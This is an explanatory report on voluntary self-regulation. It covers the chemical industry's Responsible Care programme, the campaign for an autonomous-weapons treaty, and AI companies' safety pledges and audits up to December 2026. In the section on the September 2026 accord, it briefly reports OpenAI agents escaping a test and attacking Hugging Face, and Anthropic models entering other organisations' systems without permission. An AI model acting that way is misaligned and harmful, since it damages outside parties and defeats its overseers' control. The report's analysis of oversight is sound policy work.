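King and Lenox next compared how much the scores changed from year to year, allowing for a firm's size, its starting score and similar differences. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms typically differed by about 0.8. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left the programme. This estimate was negative too, but could have been due to chance. They therefore thought there was better evidence that the programme had no benefit than that it did harm.

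Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. One of King and Lenox's estimates is that the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about eleven percentage points for non-members and about two for members. They suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it.

The study has weaknesses. Members may have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. The comparison would also be unfair if companies joined because they found pollution unusually hard to reduce and wanted help. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking at each firm's other plants. For instance, if local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join the programme, that pressure has no direct effect on Dow's plant in Louisiana, so any change there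 is more likely to come from membership. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and still found no reduction in pollution relative to output. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants did worse.

### Free-riding on a shared reputation

A free-rider benefits from other people's efforts without contributing. Here the shared benefit was the industry's reputation. A member that bought cleaner equipment paid the whole cost, but every chemical company shared any gain in public trust. A member that did very little could still point to the code after an accident as proof that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox expected such a code to attract poor performers who wanted cover, and to tempt members to relax after joining. Their membership figures fit the first prediction well, while their figures on improvement support the second less strongly.

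Some scholars argued that a code could work without penalties, through embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good methods. The association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could put pressure on laggards. But good methods do not always spread, even when they save money. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a project between an environmental group and Dow that cut toxic emissions by 37 percent and saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other firms to join similar projects, and none accepted.

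Responsible Care may still have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank after the programme began. If the programme did protect the industry's reputation, it also reduced the pressure that was supposed to make its members improve.

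King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had a reputation for greatly improving safety. The institute had fewer members, which competed less with one another, and it had the backing of a government regulator. It twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

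### Outside certification

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005 members also had to be certified by outside auditors. King later cited a federal report crediting his research with helping the programme to "achieve its promise" (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

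Later research has found little sign of that. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect of certification on emissions. An early draft (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) had reported a decline, but the published version did not. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

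The code's content may explain this. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that it required companies to assess their risks, write emergency plans and train staff, but did not set a level of performance they had to reach. An auditor can confirm that a company has a plan without finding out whether the plan works. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. It does not compare members with other companies.

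The best evidence for the programme concerns accidents before certification. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 69 percent between 1988 and 2001. Another of their methods gave an effect less than a quarter as large, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain, but both methods found one. Companies had more reason of their own to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, because an explosion destroys the owner's plant while emissions mostly harm other people. A code without penalties may therefore work where members gain directly from following it.

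### Pledges as a way to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, developed a model in which companies regulate themselves to forestall a law. In the model, people who want a law have to spend time and money to get one. Voluntary improvements leave the law less to achieve, so companies improve just enough that campaigning for it is no longer worth the expense and effort.

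Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would make an industry cut its pollution by 10 tonnes. Each tonne removed is worth $2 million to local residents and costs the industry $1.5 million. A campaign for the law would cost the residents $8 million and would certainly succeed. If the industry does nothing, the residents will campaign, because the law is worth $20 million to them.

But suppose the industry first cuts 6 tonnes voluntarily. The law would now remove only the other 4 tonnes. That is worth $8 million to the residents, the same as the cost of the campaign, so they would gain nothing by campaigning and don't do it. A voluntary cut of 5 tonnes would have been too small to prevent the campaign, since removing the remaining 5 would be worth $10 million to them.

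| Invented example | Residents win a law | Industry cuts just enough to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution removed | 10 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| Value to residents | $20 million | $12 million |
| Cost of the campaign | $8 million | None |
| Residents' net gain | $12 million | $12 million |
| Cost to industry | $15 million | $9 million |

The industry saves $6 million and the residents are no worse off than under the law, although 4 more tonnes of pollution remain. The industry has to offer more when people can organise against it more easily. It would have to cut 9 tonnes if a campaign cost only $2 million, but could safely do nothing if a campaign cost $20 million. Maxwell and colleagues tested this and found that companies reduced toxic releases more when membership of conservation groups grew. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, though it might also reflect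 pressure from customers or lawsuits.

The residents come out even only if they know what the industry has done. If companies announce a 6-tonne cut but make only a 2-tonne cut, residents who believe them get $4 million instead of $12 million and still don't campaign. The example also treats the industry as a single company. With ten equal firms, each firm's share would be a 0.6-tonne cut costing $900,000, and each would prefer to leave the cuts to the other nine. Responsible Care was vulnerable to both problems because it set no reduction amounts and let members assess their own performance.

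Critics believe the programme's purpose was to avoid regulation. Michael Givel, whom Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite, read previously confidential documents from the association and concluded that the code was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. This is evidence of what the industry wanted, but it doesn't show that Congress would otherwise have passed another law. The evidence that membership softened the enforcement of existing law is firmer. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that members received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than other companies, and that their inspections may have been more lenient.

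### Pledges as preparation for a law

The opposing argument is that a pledge makes a later law easier to write and pass. Companies develop procedures that legislators can copy, and they train people to carry them out. Companies that keep an expensive pledge also have a reason to want a law, since it would impose the same cost on competitors that made no pledge.

The industry's emergency planning fits the first part of this argument. Companies were already working with local officials when Congress made such planning compulsory, and according to the Hill and Knowlton paper, the act still needed much voluntary help from industry to achieve its purposes. Coglianese and Nash likewise compare Responsible Care with a section of the Clean Air Act on preventing chemical accidents. The association's experience also helped when it advised the negotiators of the 1993 chemical weapons treaty. However,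 a law can resemble an earlier pledge because both respond to the same disaster, and Congress had Bhopal in mind when it passed the 1986 act, regardless of what companies had volunteered.

This case gives less support to the idea that companies will seek a law to bind their rivals. Responsible Care's members were the large, well-known firms that should have had the strongest interest in such a law, yet the industry had opposed the 1986 act. It changed its view only after operating under the law. By 1995 the association was calling the public inventory of toxic releases "a very successful venture", according to the Center for American Progress.

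The reporting duty, which had no voluntary precedent in the industry's 1985 programme, exposed companies to more outside pressure than the code did. It gave King and Lenox the data to test the code and made campaigning easier. In April 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched a website where people could enter their postcode and see which companies were releasing toxic chemicals nearby. Graham and Miller report that the association's president almost immediately warned members that they would have to make further cuts.

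## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Campaigners have spent thirteen years seeking a binding treaty on weapons that choose their own targets, hoping to repeat the success of the landmine ban. They formed a similar coalition and made similar humanitarian arguments. Most governments now say they are concerned about these weapons. But in November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons again failed to start treaty negotiations. The convention's consensus rule had earlier blocked a ban on mines there.

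### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. A person still switches it on and decides where to send it, but sensors and software determine what it hits and when. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which discusses these weapons under the convention, similarly describes one in its *Rolling text* (2025) as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. A drone whose pilot watches a camera feed and picks the target is not autonomous.

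Some older weapons can be described as autonomous. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Even a landmine counts as a crude autonomous weapon under some definitions, because the victim sets it off.

Few supporters of a treaty want to ban every autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross says it aims to prevent the use of "the most unacceptable ones". In August 2026 it and the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a ban on any autonomous weapon whose effects its operator cannot predict and any that targets people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Rules would limit how armies use other autonomous weapons.

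### From the campaign's launch to the expert report

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Its first coordinator, Mary Wareham, had worked on the campaign to ban landmines. Jody Williams, who helped found the new coalition, shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for her work on the landmine campaign.

Governments took up the subject quickly but then moved slowly. The convention's members held their first expert meeting in 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up the formal group. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The last phrase let governments for and against a treaty work on the same text.

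The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a definition. The countries still disagreed about the text's purpose. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding agreement and that its references to human control created no new legal standards.

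Meanwhile, support for negotiations had grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had, according to the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is over a third of the world's states, the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought norms began to tip. Only 29 states had called for an immediate ban on landmines when Canada announced its separate talks, but calling for a ban is a stronger commitment than being ready to negotiate, because a government can be ready to negotiate and still want weak rules.

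### Votes in the General Assembly

Opponents have no veto in the UN General Assembly, where Austria has led a series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. The first passed in 2023 with 152 votes in favour. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia opposed all three. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In autumn 2026, 163 states backed another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

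The landmine campaign had a majority of about this size in December 1996, when the Assembly voted 156 to 0 to urge a binding agreement banning antipersonnel mines. The Assembly asked for much less in its resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2024 it arranged informal talks in New York, open to every state, and 96 attended the following May. In its 2025 resolution it merely encouraged "further exchanges" and supported the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the text ignored most states' wish to start negotiating urgently. A government could vote for the resolution without giving up a weapon or agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

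### The review conference of November 2026

Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was the last realistic chance to meet it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so delegates worked informally all week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. At first, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. During the last night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. By two in the morning, the proposal was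 to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that as well. An hour and a half later, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included prohibitions and restrictions.

States will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument that may or may not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The new mandate commits every party, including Russia and the United States, to work on a text, but any party can still block the text or insist that it remain voluntary.

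### Why the landmine method has been slower

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have had to warn about injuries that mostly have not happened yet, whereas landmine campaigners could show governments thousands of amputees. In 2017 supporters of a ban released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. In *From Landmines to Algorithms*, which compares the two campaigns, Peking University master's student Kamnerdrat (2026) argues that the lack of visible harm from autonomous weapons let opponents dismiss the campaign against them as futuristic or alarmist.

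Current wars have provided only limited evidence of weapons choosing human targets on their own. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. Activists told the Associated Press in November that armies had in a few instances used drones able to strike independently. In 2021 a UN panel described drones in Libya that their users had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not make clear whether the drones had killed anyone in that mode. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists deadly drone strikes in Ukraine and Sudan as part of the case for a treaty, but does not show that any of those drones chose its own target. Mine injuries are recognisable, but a drone's wreckage can look the same whether a pilot or a program picked the victim, so investigators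 may struggle to prove that a drone chose its target even when it did.

Autonomy is difficult to define and verify because it is something a weapon's software does, not an object that inspectors can count and destroy like a mine. In Ukraine, some drone pilots choose a target and then let software steer the last stretch, so that the attack continues if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones probably fall outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon because a person selects the target, but a software update could let the same drones find targets themselves. Governments can also exploit the difficulty of defining autonomy. China has said it supports a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper it defined them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they are launched, which few armies would want.

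Armies want drones that work under jamming. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that drones account for most casualties in Ukraine, and both sides there gain from making them less dependent on a radio link. Antipersonnel mines were never this important to most of the states that renounced them in the 1997 treaty. When mines became more valuable to Russia's neighbours after 2022, five of them left the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face that difficulty from the start, because armies already value these weapons.

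The consensus rule explains why the 2026 conference failed, but only poorly explains thirteen years without a treaty. Landmine campaigners faced the same rule in the same convention, and Canada announced separate talks before the failed review had finished. No government has yet done that for autonomous weapons, and in August Guterres and the ICRC still called the November conference "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. One likely reason is that supporters doubt the value of a treaty that the countries building the weapons would not join. Britain and France, which made mines, joined Canada's process in 1997. Kamnerdrat notes that the autonomous weapons campaign has not persuaded any permanent member of the Security Council, or any other major developer, to abandon the consensus forum.

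### Criticism of the campaign's strategy

In the best-known critique, *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that its strategy was unlikely to work because campaigners had modelled it on earlier successes instead of fitting it to the new problem. Mines and cluster munitions are particular types of weapon, but autonomy is a function that almost any weapon could have.

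Rosert and Sauer also thought campaigners relied too much on the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. It was a good argument against mines, but software might become able to tell the difference, and the objection would then no longer apply. They preferred the argument that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), the campaign group Human Rights Watch defended the use of precedents, arguing that existing treaties offered models for the parts of a new one. The central duty in its proposed treaty was to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, so the treaty did not depend on a list of weapons. Campaigners had also argued for years that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, and Stop Killer Robots now speaks of "digital dehumanisation".

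This answers much of the critique, so the two sides are closer than the article's title suggests. Strategy also becomes a less convincing explanation for the lack of a treaty, because the campaign has emphasised both human control and dignity, and neither argument has persuaded Russia. Kamnerdrat also blames division among campaigners, citing a study in which leaders pressed academic members to drop arguments about arms races because they were less moving. The campaign may have lost some expert support as a result, but a more united coalition would still have faced the Russian veto in Geneva.

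### Banning a weapon before armies use it

Campaigners argue that governments should act before these weapons become common, and they have two main precedents. One began in 1863, when Russia developed a bullet that exploded on hitting a hard surface, for blowing up ammunition wagons. A later version also exploded in soft targets, including people. The Russian government did not want to use it on soldiers or face it from others, so it invited other states to a conference in St Petersburg. In December 1868 the states at the conference renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. They reasoned that a weapon need only disable a soldier, and that making his wounds worse for no military gain went too far.

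The rule narrowed after airmen in the First World War fired explosive bullets at balloons and aircraft, and states came to accept this. The customary rule today forbids using bullets that explode inside the human body.

The other precedent is the convention's own protocol on blinding lasers. By 1995 the United States was developing lasers that could blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Sweden pressed for a ban, and the United States dropped its opposition that September. In October the parties adopted the protocol by consensus, at the same Vienna conference that failed to agree on mines. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons. Russia, China and the United States have joined, and no army has openly fielded a blinding laser since.

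In the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), legal consultant Natalie Nunn concludes from the history of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that early, narrow and technically clear bans work best. Once armies depend on a weapon, she argues, regulation takes longer and is easier to reverse. She adds that targeting software would be harder to remove than a minefield, which people can map and clear, because software spreads through military doctrine and supply chains.

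The two successes may owe less to timing than she suggests. In both cases the states that could make the weapon decided they could do without it. Russia proposed the ban on its own bullet, and the protocol did not restrict the major powers' other uses of lasers. The 1899 ban on gas shells was also early, but it failed in 1915 once an army thought gas might help it win. States may find it easier to ban a weapon early when they expect little from it.

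Acting early has advantages, because governments have no stockpiles to destroy and fewer officers and manufacturers have a stake in the weapon. But there are also few victims to persuade the public, and negotiators have to guess how the weapon will develop. The 1899 delegates banned projectiles that spread poison gas but did not think of releasing the gas from cylinders. The early period may be ending for autonomous weapons, since armies have already built some of the technology while states are still arguing about the harm.

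### Political declarations on military AI

Some governments have pursued voluntary commitments instead. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI (REAIM), where the United States launched a political declaration. Governments that endorse it say they will use military AI lawfully, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not Russia or China. The declaration covers far more than weapons, including software that advises commanders, but it prohibits nothing. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 omitted this.

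The non-binding approach brought in a major weapons developer that rejected a treaty, and it may spread useful habits such as legal reviews of new weapons. It has also proved easy to abandon. About sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed the text of the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its text, and that the United States and China both declined. Separate American and Chinese statements on human control are also non-binding.

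Some campaigners worry that declarations let governments look responsible while avoiding a treaty, much as companies in Maxwell and colleagues' model regulate themselves to forestall a law. But Austria and many other states have supported both declarations and a treaty, and the treaty's main opponents would probably have resisted it even without the declarations.

### Leaving the consensus forum

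Løvold argues that states serious about regulating autonomous weapons must now look outside the convention. They could hold independent talks, as Canada and Norway did, or negotiate through the General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states laid some groundwork by calling for the urgent negotiation of a binding agreement. Petrova thinks this kind of regional leadership helped the landmine ban. But Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted by Deen, expects any move to depend on what the talks achieve in 2027 and 2028. Waiting would let supporters show that they had exhausted the official route, but it would also give armies two more years to adopt the weapons.

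A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain some states even if Russia and the United States stayed out. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warns that these weapons could soon be widely accessible. If he is right, many of the states that might join are also future buyers. Sceptics can point to the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt and no nuclear-armed state has joined. That precedent may be less relevant to autonomous weapons, because only a few governments have acquired nuclear weapons.

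## What AI companies have pledged and whether they kept it

Since 2023, governments have sought or written four sets of safety promises for AI companies, and King Charles III has helped to produce a fifth. There is no legal penalty for breaking them, as with the political declarations on military AI. The most detailed evidence on whether companies kept their promises concerns the first set, which they made to the White House in 2023.

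### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The companies promised to test their models for dangers by attacking them and letting outsiders do the same, a practice called red-teaming. They agreed to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, and to reward people who reported flaws. They also agreed to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Finally, they promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish reports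 on what their models can and cannot do, study harm to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

The pledge was three pages long and often vague. For example, companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what powers those teams should have. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had no obligations under it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Neither version made anyone responsible for checking whether companies complied.

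### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on about a quarter, largely because the commitments were ambiguous, and the whole team settled those cases.

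The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent (4 of 30).

| Signed | Scores (percent) | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 | 69 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Adobe 50, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 | 45 |
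| July 2024 | Apple 13 | 13 |

The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7 percent, but its averages come out right only if Adobe scored 50.

The six highest scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The first signatories had slightly longer to publish documents, but both 2023 groups had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some later signatories hardly develop models at all, so a promise to protect model weights barely applied to them.

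A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

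The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, at a single date, whereas King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. OpenAI might have done as well without signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after making a pledge, on what they did about each promise and what they would have done anyway.

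### The G7 code and the Seoul commitments

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published an eleven-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of talks called the Hiroshima process and covers subjects such as risk management, security and public reporting. Governments wrote it, and companies have not signed it in the way they signed the White House commitments. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published answers from companies that choose to fill in a questionnaire about how they apply the code.

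Sixteen companies made more demanding pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits in their framework.

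Each company set its own limits, so even a lax framework could satisfy the pledge. But the companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and outsiders could check whether they did. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published one.

Some of these frameworks had practical effects. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced tighter security and stricter filters for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took similar measures with an agent it released in July. Neither company had established that its model had crossed the risk threshold in its framework. Each decided for itself to add the safeguards, which it described as a precaution.

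### What companies said when they fell short

Finnemore and Sikkink treat an excuse for breaking a rule as a sign that the actor recognises the rule. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on that test.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing the usual safety report. It told journalists that the release was experimental, and published a short report about three weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Google argued that this release was an exception, and never claimed that it was free to release models without a safety report. The United States had similarly argued that landmines in Korea were a special case.

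xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft framework ready for the February 2025 deadline. It said it would publish a new version within three months, then let the date pass without a public explanation and published the framework in August. A company that feels bound by a deadline would normally say something about missing it.

The other two companies changed the promise itself. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it would announce the change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models before it had adequate safeguards for them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to be the only company keeping such a commitment while competitors were racing ahead.

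Both companies openly gave competition as their reason. The same free-rider problem weakened Responsible Care, though here the companies described it themselves. Their explanations suggest that they accept a duty to be open about safety but not a duty to hold back when rivals don't.

Jurkovich would ask what consequences the companies faced for any of this. Google received some bad press and a critical open letter. The companies explained themselves to journalists and on their own websites, and nobody who received the explanations had the authority to reject them.

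### The White House accord of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026 AI companies were under more pressure. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed an incident. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a new pledge at the White House. Some reports replace xAI with SpaceX, which had bought it earlier that year. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed a pledge in 2023, attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

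The pledge goes by two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. These are the same document. Both reports describe a text with the same date, signatories and remark about future laws, and with the same four layers of control:

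1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
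4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared it to a constitution. The accord has no penalties, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would take the steps whether or not anyone required them to.

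Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts this kind of pledge when public demand for a law is growing. A poll published a week before the pledge had found that three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had done too little to prevent serious damage. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) traces the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Stan cites reports that Zuckerberg drafted the pledge. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a stopgap while Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked.

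But the companies' motives may have differed. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and so did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. Nobody can tell yet whether the accord will lead to a law or replace one.

### What the auditors will check

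The accord is much shorter than the 2023 commitments, at fewer than 400 words according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). But it is better on verification because each company has to let an outsider examine its controls.

The auditors' task is still narrow. They will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The accord sets no minimum level of safety for models. Responsible Care had the same gap, and researchers found little sign that outside audits helped. The auditors will also report to the company's board, and the signatories did not promise to publish the results. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the audits but wanted auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*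 (2026).

The September text set no deadlines, but the companies and a White House task force agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

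LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls these deadlines binding but adds that the consequences of missing one are unknown. Stan's description of them as voluntary is more accurate. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies and the task force had not yet defined which "key areas" the controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on an American one.

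Even so, it will be easier to check in January whether a company has hired an auditor than it was to check most of the 2023 promises. The deadlines also make the justification test easier to apply, because a company that misses one will have to explain why or stay noticeably silent.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 King Charles presented ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. They grew out of a meeting he had hosted in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, drafted the principles with Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Under the principles, developers should make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", people should stay in control of it, and society should share its benefits fairly.

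Reports differ on whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the document has no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The companies certainly helped write it. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the foundation does not intend the principles to prescribe a system of regulation.

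In Jurkovich's terms, these are mostly principles rather than norms. If an AI system turned out to be dishonest, critics could not point to a specific step that any company had promised to take. This may be why the companies could agree on ten principles in about three months, despite what the king called "robust debate".

### Cheap promises and expensive ones

The 2023 scores are still the best guide to which kinds of promise companies keep. Wang and colleagues' results for single indicators vary far more than the companies' overall scores:

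| Promise made in 2023 | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report which uses their models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
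| Test for every type of risk named in the pledge | 2 |
| Give real powers or resources to a trust and safety team | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The promises at the top required very little of companies. Describing what a model can do, for example, also advertises it. All sixteen companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium that a US government agency had set up, but it isn't clear that members used it to tell one another about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave government testers direct access to their models.

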